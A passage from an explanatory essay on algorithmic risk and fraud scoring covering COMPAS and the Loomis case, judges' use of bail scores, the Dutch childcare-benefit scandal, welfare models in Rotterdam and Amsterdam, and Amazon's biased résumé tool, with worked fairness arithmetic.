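A full COMPAS assessment has dozens of scales, most of which describe needs such as housing or drug treatment. The dispute is about the few that predict risk. According to Northpointe's *COMPAS Risk & Need Assessment System* (2012), the company developed its general recidivism (reoffending) scale on people who were starting probation or awaiting sentence. It was developed to predict any arrest within two years, even for a minor offence. The main inputs are criminal history, criminal associates, drug involvement and early signs of delinquency. Some come from official records and the rest from a questionnaire or interview.

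The company's *Practitioners Guide to COMPAS* (2012) gives the form of the violence scale:

score = −w₁ × age − w₂ × age at first arrest + w₃ × history of violence + w₄ × problems with work and education + w₅ × history of breaking supervision rules

Northpointe set each weight by how strongly the item predicted new violent offences in its data, but it keeps the weights secret. COMPAS is therefore a learned system, though a simple one in which people chose the inputs and only the weights came from data. Stanford Law School's *COMPAS PRRS II Factsheet* (2019) describes the pretrial scale as a similar equation, whose inputs include employment and how long someone has lived in the neighbourhood. Race is not an input, but some of these items can act as proxies for it.

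Age strongly affects the violence score. The guide describes a 51-year-old man who scores 3 out of 10 despite five past arrests for assault, domestic violence and other violent or weapons offences. If he were 25, and police had first arrested him at 16 instead of 33, he would score 8.

That number is a rank within a comparison group, which the agency picks. An 8 means that the person's raw score is higher than about 70% of the scores in the group, not that the person has an 80% chance of arrest. Scores of 1 to 4 count as low, 5 to 7 as medium and 8 to 10 as high, though agencies can change these cutoffs.

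COMPAS also predicts arrests, which are a poor record of crime. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) cites FBI figures showing that police solved 46% of violent crimes and 19% of property crimes. Arrest data therefore miss many people who reoffend, and they also count innocent people who are arrested as reoffenders. If police arrest one group more readily for the same behaviour, a score can predict that group's arrests accurately and still overstate how much crime the group commits.

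### Error rates in Broward County

In *Machine Bias*, published in May 2016, the news organisation ProPublica accused COMPAS of bias against Black defendants. It compared an 18-year-old Black woman who had taken a child's bicycle and scooter with a 41-year-old white man who had shoplifted tools and had earlier convictions for armed robbery. COMPAS rated her high risk and him low risk. Two years later she had no new charges, and he was serving eight years for a warehouse burglary. The comparison is weak evidence of bias, because similar pairs are easy to find among thousands of cases and her age alone would have raised her score.

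For ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, reporters obtained the scores of everyone assessed in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014. The county mainly used COMPAS to decide whom to release before trial, so the reporters kept only the pretrial scores and matched them to court records. They calculated error rates for 7,214 people, treating a score of 5 or more as a prediction of rearrest.

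| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| People | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| Rearrested within two years (base rate) | 51% | 39% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate | 28% | 48% |
| Positive predictive value (PPV) | 63% | 59% |

Among people whom police did not rearrest, COMPAS had flagged Black defendants as higher risk nearly twice as often as white ones. Differences in age and criminal record explain part of this gap. Chouldechova found that the odds of a false positive were 2.6 times as high for Black defendants, and still 1.7 times as high after she adjusted for age, sex, prior offences and the seriousness of the charge.

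Northpointe replied that a fair score should correspond to the same likelihood of rearrest whatever a defendant's race. The last row of the table shows that its score came close to this standard, since flagged Black and white defendants were about equally likely to be rearrested. On this view, a judge who treated two people with the same score differently because of their race would be discriminating.

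The data had a flaw that affects some of these figures. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) showed that the reporters had required two years of follow-up for people without a new arrest but not for people with one. This left too many reoffenders in the data and raised the overall rearrest rate from 36% to 45%. Correcting the error barely changes the false positive and false negative rates, because the first is calculated only among people who were not rearrested and the second only among people who were. If those rates stay the same, the PPV for all defendants falls from 61% to about 52%, and the rearrest rate among people rated low falls from 31% to about 24%.

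The violence score was much less useful. Only 20% of the people it flagged were later arrested for a violent crime, compared with 11% of everyone in that sample.

### How both sides can be right

ProPublica measured how many of the people who were not rearrested COMPAS had flagged, while Northpointe measured how many of the people COMPAS had flagged were rearrested. Chouldechova showed how the two measures are connected.

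Take a group of N people with base rate p, so that police will rearrest pN of them. The score correctly flags pN × (1 − FNR), where FNR is the false negative rate. If a share PPV of all flags is correct, each correct flag comes with (1 − PPV)/PPV false ones. Dividing the number of false flags by the (1 − p)N people whom police do not rearrest gives the false positive rate (FPR):

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

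Suppose a score has a PPV of 0.6 and a false negative rate of 0.4 in each of two groups of 1,000 people, with base rates of 50% and 30%.

| | Base rate 50% | Base rate 30% |
|---|---|---|
| People who will be rearrested | 500 | 300 |
| Correctly flagged (60% of them) | 300 | 180 |
| Wrongly flagged (40% of all flags) | 200 | 120 |
| People who will not be rearrested | 500 | 700 |
| False positive rate | 40% | 17% |

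A flag is equally likely to be correct in both groups, and the score misses the same share of people who will be rearrested in each. Yet people who will not be rearrested are more than twice as likely to be flagged in the first group. When rearrest rates differ between groups, a score with equal PPVs (the share of flagged people who are rearrested) must have unequal false positive rates, unequal false negative rates or both. Developers cannot remove this constraint by improving the formula, unless every flag is correct or the score flags nobody who will be rearrested.

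The identity does not fully explain the gap in Broward. If COMPAS had missed 28% of white reoffenders, the same share as for Black reoffenders, and its PPV for white defendants had stayed at 59%, the white false positive rate would have been 32%. The actual rate was 23%, because white defendants' scores were clustered at the low end, so a single cut-off flagged fewer of them whether or not they reoffended. The base rates, 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants, also come from arrests, and nobody knows how much of the difference reflects policing.

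### Choosing a cut-off

Raising the cut-off for everyone lowers the false positive rates for Black and white defendants but does not make them equal. When ProPublica flagged only scores of 8 or more, the rates fell to 16% for Black defendants and 5% for white defendants. The gap shrank from about 22 percentage points to 11, but Black defendants were now three times as likely as white defendants to be wrongly flagged, up from twice as likely.

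A court could instead hold the PPV fixed and lower the false positive rate of the group with the higher base rate. In the example above, cutting the false positive rate from 40% to 17% would mean flagging about 129 of that group's 500 reoffenders instead of 300. Chouldechova calculates that in Broward this would miss around 70% of Black reoffenders.

She suggests that in some cases it may be better to give up equal PPVs by setting a different cut-off for each group. Both error rates could then be much closer across the groups. But two people with the same score could be treated differently because of their race, and American courts would probably not allow that.

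Whichever measure a court tries to equalise, it still has to decide how bad each error is. If failing to flag a reoffender is c times as bad as wrongly flagging someone else, total harm is lowest when the court flags everyone whose chance of rearrest is above 1/(1 + c). Chouldechova cites estimates of c from 2.6 to more than 15, which give cut-offs of 28% and about 6%. With the data corrected, people rated low in Broward had a rearrest rate of about 24%. A person with that average risk would not be flagged at the 28% cut-off, but nearly everyone rated low would be flagged at 6%. Anyone who finds the latter absurd must think that needless detention does more harm than the higher estimate assumes. The right cut-off also depends on what a flag leads to, because a mistaken offer of drug treatment does less damage than a mistaken month in jail.

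### Untrained people and a two-variable model

Even a score with a well-chosen cut-off is worth buying only if it predicts better than the alternatives. *The accuracy, fairness, and limits of predicting recidivism* (Dressel and Farid, 2018) compared COMPAS with people recruited online, most of whom had little or no experience of criminal justice. Each participant read short descriptions of 50 Broward defendants and predicted who would be rearrested within two years. The descriptions gave age, sex, charge and criminal record, but not race. The average participant was right about 62% of the time. The majority view of the 20 people who judged each defendant was right 67% of the time, compared with 65% for COMPAS.

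The majority view also had unequal false positive rates, 37% for Black defendants and 27% for white ones, although nobody had been told the defendants' race. Dressel and Farid then fitted a simple model that used only age and number of previous convictions, and it was right 67% of the time. *An Analysis of Prisoner Reentry and Parole Risk Using COMPAS*, a study of 91,334 people on parole in California, had already found that a model using four basic facts about age, sex and arrests did as well as COMPAS.

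In its *Official Response to Science Advances*, COMPAS's developer, equivant (formerly Northpointe), objected that Dressel and Farid had wrongly said COMPAS used 137 inputs, when most of those questions measure needs and do not affect the risk score. This corrects a mistake but doesn't make COMPAS more accurate. The company's other objection, that the study had no independent validation sample, matters more. The researchers fitted and tested their two-variable model on defendants from the same county, while the company had developed COMPAS elsewhere.

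The comparison with people has weaknesses too. A judge doesn't have 20 colleagues voting on every case, and the average individual did slightly worse than COMPAS. The participants weren't judges, and they learned after each answer whether they had been right, which judges rarely do. *The limits of human predictions of recidivism* (Lin, Jung and colleagues, 2020) repeated the experiment, again without judges, and found a similar result under the original conditions. When participants got no feedback, or got more information about each defendant, as a real case file would provide, the statistical models usually did better than they did.

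### The Loomis case

If two facts predict about as well as COMPAS, a court gains little from a formula it cannot see. Eric Loomis challenged the formula's secrecy in Wisconsin. Prosecutors said he had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. A COMPAS report rated him high risk on all three risk scales, and the judge cited the report among his reasons for ruling out probation. He sentenced Loomis to six years in prison followed by five years of supervision.

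Loomis argued that he could not check the accuracy of a secret formula, that a score based on group data denied him an individualized sentence, and that COMPAS should not take his sex into account. The Wisconsin Supreme Court ruled against him in July 2016. In *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis*, Justice Ann Walsh Bradley (2016) wrote that he could at least check the report's 21 answers about his record, such as his 12 previous arrests, and argue that other evidence showed the score was wrong.

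The court allowed judges to consider a risk score but not to use it to decide whether someone goes to prison or for how long. They may use it to help assess whether a person can live safely under supervision in the community, as long as it is not the deciding factor and they give independent reasons for the sentence. These uses are hard to separate in practice, because a judge who decides that someone is too dangerous for probation will usually send that person to prison.

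Every presentence report with a COMPAS score must now include written warnings to the judge that the formula is secret, that scores identify high-risk groups and not particular high-risk individuals, that some studies suggest the tool disproportionately rates minorities as high risk, that nobody has validated it on Wisconsin's population, and that Northpointe did not develop it for sentencing. The court wanted the warnings updated as new evidence appeared.

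A judge who reads the warnings learns to be sceptical of the score but not how much to discount it. Error rates for Wisconsin defendants would have been more useful, and the state could have measured them without seeing the formula. Wisconsin's corrections department had chosen COMPAS in 2012. In *New York State COMPAS-Probation Risk and Need Assessment Study*, Lansing (2012) checked the tool's recidivism scale against rearrests in New York and found its accuracy satisfactory.

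The court reasoned that men reoffend more often, so a tool that ignored sex would misjudge both men and women. But the state said that Wisconsin ranked each person against others of the same sex. A woman can then score 8 because her risk is high for a woman, even if a man with the same chance of rearrest would score lower. ProPublica's figures from Broward are consistent with this, since about 48% of women rated high risk reoffended within two years, compared with 61% of men. A judge who assumes "high" means the same risk for both sexes will overestimate the women's risk.

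Two justices agreed with the result but added reservations. Chief Justice Patience Roggensack stressed that judges may consider COMPAS but not rely on it. Justice Shirley Abrahamson complained that neither side's lawyers could explain how the tool worked, and that her colleagues had refused a brief from Northpointe even though the court "needed all the help it could get."

Researchers have since tried to work out parts of the formula from public data, and concluded in *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction* that COMPAS probably does not treat age in the simple linear way that Northpointe's guide describes. If so, ProPublica's adjustment for age may have been wrong, and some of the racial gap that remained after it may be due to age. Nobody outside the company can settle this while the weights are secret.

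The trial judge later said he would have given Loomis the same sentence without the score, and the Wisconsin Supreme Court accepted this. He may be right, but a single case is not enough to tell whether the score affected the sentence.

### Judges with and without scores

The best argument for risk scores is that judges predict badly without them. Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, trained a model on more than 700,000 bail cases in New York City. The model predicted whether a defendant would return to court, which was all that judges there were supposed to consider. Judges had released nearly half of the 1% of defendants the model rated riskiest, and more than half of those released failed to appear.

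The researchers could not see what jailed defendants would have done if released (the problem of selective labels). They partly got around this by comparing judges who saw similar cases but differed in leniency. Starting with the people whom lenient judges had released, they let the model pick who else to jail until it matched a stricter judge's jailing rate, then compared the results. In a simulation of the whole city, the model could cut missed court dates by up to 25% without jailing more people, or jail up to 42% fewer people without more missed dates. It could reduce racial disparities in jailing at the same time.

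Those gains assume that the model makes the decision, but a judge sees the score and can ignore it. *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (Stevenson, 2018) studied Kentucky, where a 2011 law required judges to consider a risk score when setting bail. Judges changed their decisions at first, but the share of defendants released rose only slightly, and over time judges returned to their old habits. Missed court dates and new arrests before trial rose a little. *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score* (Albright, 2019), which also studied Kentucky, found that judges were more likely to override a recommendation of release without cash bail for moderate-risk Black defendants than for similar white ones. Judges can therefore apply a score unequally even if its error rates are equal.

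Virginia gave its judges a risk score for sentencing. Stevenson and Doleac (2024), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, found that people with high scores got longer sentences and people with low scores got shorter ones, but found no solid evidence that reoffending fell. One reason was that judges were often lenient with young defendants, whom the score rated as risky because of their age. Judges may have understood the risk but thought young people deserved less blame. If so, some decisions that look like bad predictions in studies such as the New York one may reflect a difference in aims.

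These studies compare periods or places, so other differences could have influenced the results. A trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, avoided this problem by effectively choosing at random the cases in which the judge saw a score. The score came from the Public Safety Assessment, which uses a published formula to add up points for nine facts about a defendant's age, charge and record. Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2023) found that showing the score to the judge made little difference to bail decisions overall. Using the same trial, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025) found no significant improvement in the accuracy of the decisions in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* Following the tool's recommendations automatically would have done worse than leaving the decision to the judge, and would have imposed unnecessary cash bail on non-white defendants more often than on white ones.

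The New York model, whose result seems to contradict this one, was far more complex and had learned from hundreds of thousands of local cases. Judges also differ. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) studied bail judges who could override an algorithm. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm would have done, and most of their overrides were no better than random. The other 10% beat it on both accuracy and fairness. To find out which of its judges belong to that 10%, a court would have to record every override and follow up the results.

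## Fraud scores for Dutch benefit claimants

Between 2013 and 2019, a model selected many of the benefit claims that Dutch officials checked. The officials did not see its scores or reasons, so they could not set aside a score they distrusted, the way a judge can. The model belonged to Toeslagen, the agency that pays allowances for rent, childcare and other costs, which was then a branch of the tax authority. Toeslagen wrongly treated thousands of parents as fraudsters and demanded back childcare money they could not repay, and the cabinet resigned over the affair in 2021.

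Toeslagen pays these allowances in advance, based on what claimants report, and settles the final amount later, so a mistake can grow into a large debt before anyone notices. The model was meant to prevent misuse and to find mistakes in rent and childcare applications before Toeslagen paid out.

### Labels and indicators

Staff built the model in 2013 from applications that officials had already checked and labelled right or wrong, according to a letter to parliament from the finance ministry (Ministerie van Financiën, 2021). A wrong application was not necessarily dishonest, so "fraud score" is a loose name for the result. Toeslagen itself blurred the difference between error and fraud. Some of the first examples came from the forerunner of its fraud register, according to a second letter from the ministry (Ministerie van Financiën, 2021).

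The Ministerie van Financiën's *Gegevensbeschermingseffectbeoordeling* (2021), an assessment of the model's effects on privacy, describes the next steps. Officials suggested indicators, which were characteristics that might point to a mistake. Software kept the indicators that helped separate incorrect applications from correct ones and gave each a weight. The resulting scorecard assigned points for each indicator and added them up.

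Toeslagen's risk classification model for childcare benefit used 42 indicators at one time or another from 2014 to 2019, according to the ministry's list, *Indicatoren gebruikt bij het risicoclassificatiemodel voor kinderopvangtoeslag door de jaren heen*. They included income, having a partner, the distance between home and nursery, the number of people registered at the address and unpaid health insurance premiums.

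Another indicator was whether the claimant had Dutch nationality. Dual nationals counted as Dutch, and the model did not distinguish between foreign nationalities. The ministry said it included the indicator because officials had found more mistakes in applications from people without Dutch nationality, and because a criminal gang had recently claimed allowances in the names of people it brought from Bulgaria.

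The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, the Dutch data protection authority, obtained eight scorecards for its 2020 report *Belastingdienst/Toeslagen De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag*. In May 2018, the nationality indicator could change a claimant's total by nine points. Toeslagen removed it from the childcare model in October 2018, because it no longer helped predict mistakes, and from the rent model after April 2019. The authority found the indicator's use in the childcare model unlawful and discriminatory. The minister accepted that non-Dutch claimants had been more likely to face a check, according to *Besluit tot boeteoplegging* (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, 2021), the decision that fined him.

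Nationality alone could not get anyone selected. The Ministerie van Financiën (2022) later found that selected claimants differed from others on many indicators, so most would probably have stayed in the highest-risk group even if one answer had been different. But nine points could move a borderline claimant into that group, and nobody can now reconstruct how often that happened.

People without Dutch nationality were still overrepresented among the highest childcare scores after the model stopped using nationality. Toeslagen found this in late 2019, when it examined the top 1,000 scores from one month of that year. Single parents and families with incomes below €20,000 were also overrepresented. Low earners receive the largest allowances, which explains part of this pattern. Other indicators can also act as proxies for nationality. In some years the model used the age of a person's citizen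 service number, which Toeslagen had included to estimate how long someone had been in the Netherlands.

### What the reviewing official saw

Every month, before Toeslagen made its payments, the model gave each pending application a score from 0 to 1. The average score was 0.05, and more than 90% of applications scored below 0.2. Toeslagen sent the highest-scoring applications to officials for manual review, and the number it sent depended on how many officials were free. An employee told the data protection authority that the model passed on the top 100. The average number selected each month must have been higher, since Toeslagen's own totals come to about 370 childcare selections a month from 2014 to November 2019.

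The officials did not know the score or why the model had picked the case. This protected them from one form of automation bias, because they could not defer to a high score they had not seen. But they had to search the whole application without knowing what the problem might be, and they could not tell the claimant what had raised doubts. They compared the application with the legal requirements and asked for documents if something seemed wrong.

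Selection did some harm before an official made any decision. New applicants sometimes waited months for their first payment, and the ministry accepts that this could put them in financial difficulty. People who already had an allowance kept receiving the old amount but had to wait for any increase. These delays also affected people whose applications were correct.

*Data-analyse uitkomsten handmatige behandeling na selectie door het Risicoclassificatiemodel Toeslagen*, Toeslagen's analysis of the reviews from 2014 to 2019, gives the outcomes.

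| | Childcare | Rent |
|---|---|---|
| Applications selected | 26,054 | 66,828 |
| Allowance stopped | 39% | 39% |
| Allowance lowered | 24% | 29% |
| Allowance unchanged | 30% | 26% |
| Allowance raised | 7% | 6% |
| Average change | −€4,488 | −€896 |

Officials cut or stopped the allowance in 63% of the childcare cases. A cut did not always mean that the application was wrong, so this figure is not the model's positive predictive value. Officials sent 18,306 letters asking childcare claimants for documents and received none in 7,946 cases. The law required a reminder before officials could stop an allowance for lack of a reply. They stopped 6,699 childcare allowances, about two-thirds of those stopped, after a first letter but no reminder. Some of those claimants may have replied in full and turned out not to qualify. The ministry also admits that officials wrongly corrected allowances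 when Toeslagen had failed to record documents properly.

The figures also lack a comparison with randomly chosen applications. If officials would have cut half of those too, the model added little.

### All-or-nothing repayments

Officials, not the model, decided whether to stop an allowance or demand money back, and until October 2019 they applied the law very strictly. Parents have to pay part of the childcare bill themselves. If a parent had left a small part of that contribution unpaid, or some information was missing, an official could treat the entire allowance as unjustified. The average childcare allowance before review was about €10,000, so a parent who had left €200 unpaid could lose or owe fifty times as much.

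Officials could label a debt the result of "intent or gross negligence". People with this label could not get a repayment plan based on what they could afford, and some fell below the subsistence level. Toeslagen often had little evidence for the label, and at times applied it automatically to debts above a certain amount. It applied the label after 12% of the childcare selections but only 1% of the rent selections, perhaps because childcare debts were larger.

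The model helped determine who was exposed to these penalties, but accounts in which it imposed them are therefore wrong. According to the ministry, people with high scores were more likely to face a large correction because selection subjected them to rules that the ministry now considers too strict.

### Tracing the harm

By early 2024, the government's recovery agency had recognised as victims of the affair 4,451 of the 20,022 people selected for a childcare check and 988 of the 59,987 selected for a rent check. These figures include some people who were harmed by a different check in another year, and exclude any victims who had not applied for recognition.

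Toeslagen tried to separate the effect of the model from the effect of its other checks in *Resultaten van het onderzoek naar de gevolgen van de handmatige behandeling* (2024). Staff who had not handled the original cases reviewed 1,200 files the model had selected and 1,200 from other checks. Two outside professors validated the design and results. For childcare, the comparison group was people Toeslagen had checked because their allowance was large.

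| Childcare files | Selected by the model | Selected for a large allowance |
|---|---|---|
| Official asked for documents | 448 of 600 | 499 of 600 |
| Reminder sent after a missing or incomplete reply | 71 of 221 | 14 of 197 |
| Official ordered manual review of all later changes | 233 of 600 | 186 of 600 |
| Entered in the fraud register within a year | 17 of 600 | 24 of 600 |
| Later recognised as a victim | 146 of 500 | 145 of 500 |

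The last row shows that people selected by the model were no more likely to be recognised victims than people selected by a simple rule about the size of their allowance. This suggests that being checked was dangerous however people were selected. Officials ordered manual review of later changes more often for people the model had selected, but those reviews seldom led to new requests for documents.

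The comparison did not test whether the model's selections were justified, and the staff did not judge the original decisions. The sample contained fixed numbers of files for each outcome, so its percentages do not describe all claimants. The comparison group for rent turned out to be unsuitable because officials had often checked those people shortly before.

Without the model, Toeslagen would probably have assigned its officials to other checks. The total harm might have been similar, but it would have fallen on different people. The best-supported criticism of the model is therefore that it steered a harmful process towards poorer people and people without Dutch nationality.

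### Group fraud investigations

Many parents came under suspicion in another way. From 2013 Toeslagen investigated people and organisations, often childcare agencies, that it suspected of arranging fraud for others. Officials could then check all the parents who used an agency. In two investigations they requested the nationality of every claimant from a particular country. The data protection authority assessed these practices separately from the model and also found their use of nationality discriminatory.

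The ministry told parliament in December 2021 that the group investigations had not used the model, but corrected this four months later. Toeslagen's screening team had added the scores to its assessments of suspected fraud and could pass them on to investigators.

The accounting firm PwC then looked for consequences of the scores, and the Ministerie van Financiën (2023) summarised its findings for parliament. In three cases the scores had contributed to the team's decision to start a group investigation. In another, the scores were among the stated reasons for starting, and Toeslagen investigated 41 people and stopped at least one allowance for 15 of them. In two further investigations, covering 130 people, the scores were one of several criteria.

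Toeslagen also used the scores to choose addresses for joint inspections with other agencies. A score contributed to the selection of 107 addresses and was the only reason for 56 of them. Allowances later changed at 11 of the 107. These numbers are small compared with the 80,000 people selected for individual checks, but they are incomplete because staff also shared scores internally on request and kept no record of it.

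### Learning from one's own investigations

Toeslagen kept retraining the model on cases the model had selected, so its choices affected what it learned next. A made-up example shows how this can go wrong. Two groups of 10,000 claimants each have mistakes in 10% of their applications. Officials check 500 randomly chosen people from group A and 500 people from group B whom somebody has reported.

| | Group A | Group B |
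|---|---|---|
| True rate of mistakes | 10% | 10% |
| People checked | 500 at random | 500 after a report |
| Mistakes found | 50 | 200 |
| Rate in the training data | 10% | 40% |

A model that can't see the reports will rate group B as four times as risky as group A. Suppose officials follow the model's ratings and check 900 more people from B and 100 more from A, this time at random within each group. They find 90 mistakes in B, so its recorded rate falls to 290 out of 1,400, or 21%. With enough further random checks, the recorded rate would approach the true 10%.

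So the loop can correct itself, at least for people who continue to be checked. This seems to have happened with nationality. The ministry says the indicator lost its influence as the model received more examples of correct applications from non-Dutch claimants, though better information for claimants may also have reduced their mistakes. The change took five years, during which non-Dutch claimants faced extra checks.

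Checking more people does not help if the labels are wrong. Suppose officials also mark 20% of group B's correct applications as wrong, perhaps because people who read little Dutch did not answer a letter. B's recorded rate would then settle at 10% + 0.2 × 90% = 28%, and the model would learn to predict the office's own errors.

Some of Toeslagen's labels were probably wrong in this way. Of the 600 model-selected childcare files in the study, 67 claimants objected or asked for a revision, and Toeslagen decided in favour of 46 of them. People with a good case are more likely to object, so 46 out of 67 is not the error rate for all 600 files. But if Toeslagen left the original verdicts in the training data, the model kept learning from them.

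A correction could also raise a person's next score directly. The model used outstanding debts to Toeslagen as an indicator in all six years, and in one year it also used whether Toeslagen had previously cut the person's allowance to zero. Someone with a wrongly imposed debt would therefore get a higher risk score the next time.

Random checks are the usual remedy because they also find mistakes among people the model scores as low-risk. Toeslagen added some randomly selected applications to its examples. Checking these could reveal people the model had missed, but it could not correct the labels if officials applied the same strict rules.

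### Rotterdam's welfare model

Journalists were able to test another Dutch model. Rotterdam began scoring its welfare recipients in 2018, according to van Schie, Candidatu and Huyskes (2025). The consultancy Accenture had built the model, which scored roughly 30,000 people. City officials considered the scores when deciding whom to investigate.

The investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports (2023) spent two years looking for a system it could examine fully, and filed more than 100 freedom-of-information requests in a dozen countries. It wanted the code, the training data and the finished model file. The code shows how a developer fitted the model, but not what the model learned. With the model file, an outsider can score invented people, changing one characteristic at a time to see its effect on the score. The training data show whom a city has investigated. Rotterdam handed over extensive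 material, though Feathers (2023), in *It Takes a Small Miracle to Learn Basic Facts About Government Algorithms*, reports that officials sent some of the key information by accident.

According to *Rotterdam Risk Scores*, an online project based on the files, the model added up the results of many small decision trees. Unlike Toeslagen's scorecard, it had no single weight for each characteristic, so the journalists had to run it to see what affected a score. Working with the magazine WIRED, they rebuilt the system and tested it on anonymised data about residents. Lighthouse Reports' *A detailed explainer on what we did and how we did it* lists mental health history, relationships and languages among the things the system scored.

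The team found that the model discriminated by ethnicity and gender and that basic flaws made it inaccurate, according to a summary published by the Rainforest Journalism Fund. Language skills could act as a proxy for ethnicity. The team's test is good evidence that a characteristic changes the score, but the city would need results from randomly chosen investigations to find out whether the groups really differ in how often they break the rules. Rotterdam told Lighthouse that it had never run code to check whether the model flagged vulnerable groups disproportionately.

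Some reporting has also exaggerated this case. The algorithm scored tens of thousands of people, but Feathers wrote that the city used it "to deny tens of thousands of people welfare benefits". According to Lighthouse's explainer, it led to investigations of hundreds of people a year, and not all of them lost benefits. Rotterdam paused the model in 2021, after government-backed auditors found that residents could not tell whether it had flagged them and that some of its data could produce biased results.

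### Amsterdam's attempt at a fairer model

*Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, also by Lighthouse, analyses the city's attempt to avoid such biases. The Toeslagen case shows why this is hard. Removing nationality from a model leaves its proxies in place. Developers can also give some training examples more weight, so that a group that officials investigated too often in the past no longer looks riskier than it is. But to choose the right weights, they have to know how much of the recorded difference between groups comes from past targeting, and they can't learn this from the old investigations.

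A model adjusted to treat groups equally on old cases may still treat them unequally on new ones, because the old cases mostly involve people someone already suspected, while a model in use may score every applicant. The city also has to choose a measure of equality, since different measures can conflict, as they did for COMPAS. A trial on new applicants is a better test than old files, provided officials also investigate a random group and don't know which cases the model picked.

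### Oversight of Dutch selection tools

The data protection authority first heard in April 2017 that Toeslagen might be using nationality to choose whom to check. That July, the tax authority told the regulator that nationality was not a selection criterion. Almost two years later, the director of Toeslagen admitted that the tax authority's answers had been wrong or incomplete. Once the regulator had the scorecards, it could confirm that nationality had been used.

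Toeslagen's own monitoring had missed the problem too. The ministry says staff evaluated the model's technical performance, the handling of cases and the money it brought in, but did not look properly at whom it selected until late 2019. Toeslagen stopped using the model that November, but only because it needed the officials to deal with a backlog of objections and complaints. It retired the model for good in July 2020 because the model did not comply with privacy law. Managers approved the required privacy assessment eight months later, in March 2021.

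In September 2021 Toeslagen decided to try a simpler method on 500 applications for rent benefit. The method used fixed warning signs, such as a rent that changed three times in quick succession, and did not learn weights from old cases. Developers had decided not to reuse the old examples of correct and incorrect applications. Officials knew why an application had been selected and told the claimant the reason, so both could focus on the likely mistake.

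The government framework *Kader met waarborgen voor selectie-instrumenten* (May 2023) sets out safeguards for all selection tools and the choices developers must record while building them. By December 2024 Toeslagen was running a second pilot of another model for rent allowance. It planned to use the results to finish assessing the model's effects on privacy and human rights, and to make any necessary changes before regular use. Officials will still review every application a model selects, as they did with the old model.

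## Software that screens job applicants

Employers often receive more applications than their staff can read closely. In 2024, people sent more than 356 million applications through Workday's recruiting software, and employers made about 27 million job offers. *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (Dayton's BIN 1340, 2026) takes these figures from people suing the company, who cite a Workday witness. With about 13 applications for every offer, a lot depends on which ones a recruiter reads first.

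### Amazon's résumé tool

In 2014 a team at Amazon began building programs that rated job applicants from one to five stars. The models learned from résumés that the company had received over ten years, most of them from men. In the Reuters story *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women*, Dastin (2018) cited five people familiar with the project and reported that the team built about 500 models for different jobs and places. The models tracked some 50,000 terms.

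The models gave little weight to skills that most technical applicants listed, such as programming. They favoured verbs more common on male engineers' résumés, such as "executed" and "captured". They gave lower scores to résumés containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and to graduates of two women's colleges.

Amazon had noticed the problem by 2015 and edited the programs to treat these terms as neutral. Other terms could still have had the same effect, and with 50,000 in total, there were too many to check by hand. Amazon gave up the project by early 2017, partly because of the bias and partly because the tool also recommended unqualified people and its results were almost random.

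It is unclear how much the tool affected applicants' chances. Dastin's sources said that recruiters looked at its recommendations but never relied on them alone. Amazon said its recruiters never used the tool to evaluate candidates, though it did not dispute that they had looked at the recommendations. Privacy International's *After three years, Amazon stopped using an AI-based hiring tool* therefore makes the tool's use sound more certain than it is. Nobody has published a count of applicants who lost a job or an interview because of the tool.

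### How a model learns past preferences

The small number of women in the data only partly explains the tool's bias against them, though it is the usual explanation. Suppose, for example, that 9,000 men and 1,000 equally qualified women applied to a company, and its recruiters hired 10% of the men but 5% of the women. The word "women's" appears on 200 of the women's résumés.

| | Résumés | Hired | Share hired |
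|---|---|---|---|
| With the word "women's" | 200 | 10 | 5% |
| Without it | 9,800 | 940 | 9.6% |

A model trained to predict who was hired will learn that the word roughly halves an applicant's chances. If the recruiters had hired 10% of each group, the word would carry no penalty, even if few women had applied. If the developers delete the word, a college, a sport or a choice of verb can still act as a proxy for gender, as other indicators could for nationality in the Dutch model.

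A shortage of women does cause bias when a model looks for résumés that resemble earlier ones. In the ACLU article *Why Amazon's Automated Hiring Tool Discriminated Against Women*, Goodman argues that this kind of matching is virtually guaranteed to reproduce the existing workforce. The public accounts don't reveal exactly what Amazon trained its models to predict, so either or both mechanisms could have been at work.

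Choosing a better label helps, but an employer sees job performance only for the people it hired (the problem of selective labels). Li, Raymond and Bergman (2025), in *Hiring as Exploration*, tested a way to address this with data from a Fortune 500 firm. A standard model trained on the firm's past decisions picked interviewees who were more likely to be hired than the firm's own choices, but far fewer of them were Black or Hispanic. A second model gave extra credit to applicants whose outcomes were harder to predict, often because the firm had interviewed few people like them. The applicants it picked were both more likely to be hired and more diverse than those the firm chose.

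### The four-fifths rule

American law prohibits some hiring practices that nobody intended to be discriminatory. Under the theory of disparate impact, a practice can be unlawful if it disproportionately excludes a protected group and the employer cannot justify it as related to the job. Guidelines that federal agencies adopted in 1978 give a rule of thumb for spotting such cases. The selection rate is the share of a group's applicants who get through, and the rule compares each group with the most successful one:

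impact ratio = selection rate of the group / highest selection rate of any group

A ratio of selection rates below 0.8 (four-fifths) generally counts as evidence of adverse impact. If 30% of men and 21% of women pass the screen, the ratio is 21/30 = 0.7, and the employer would have to explain the difference.

Now take a tool that rejects every woman whose résumé mentions a women's club or college, but treats all other applicants alike.

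| | Applicants | Got through | Selection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 1,000 | 300 | 30% |
| Women who mention a women's club or college | 100 | 0 | 0% |
| Other women | 900 | 270 | 30% |
| All women | 1,000 | 270 | 27% |

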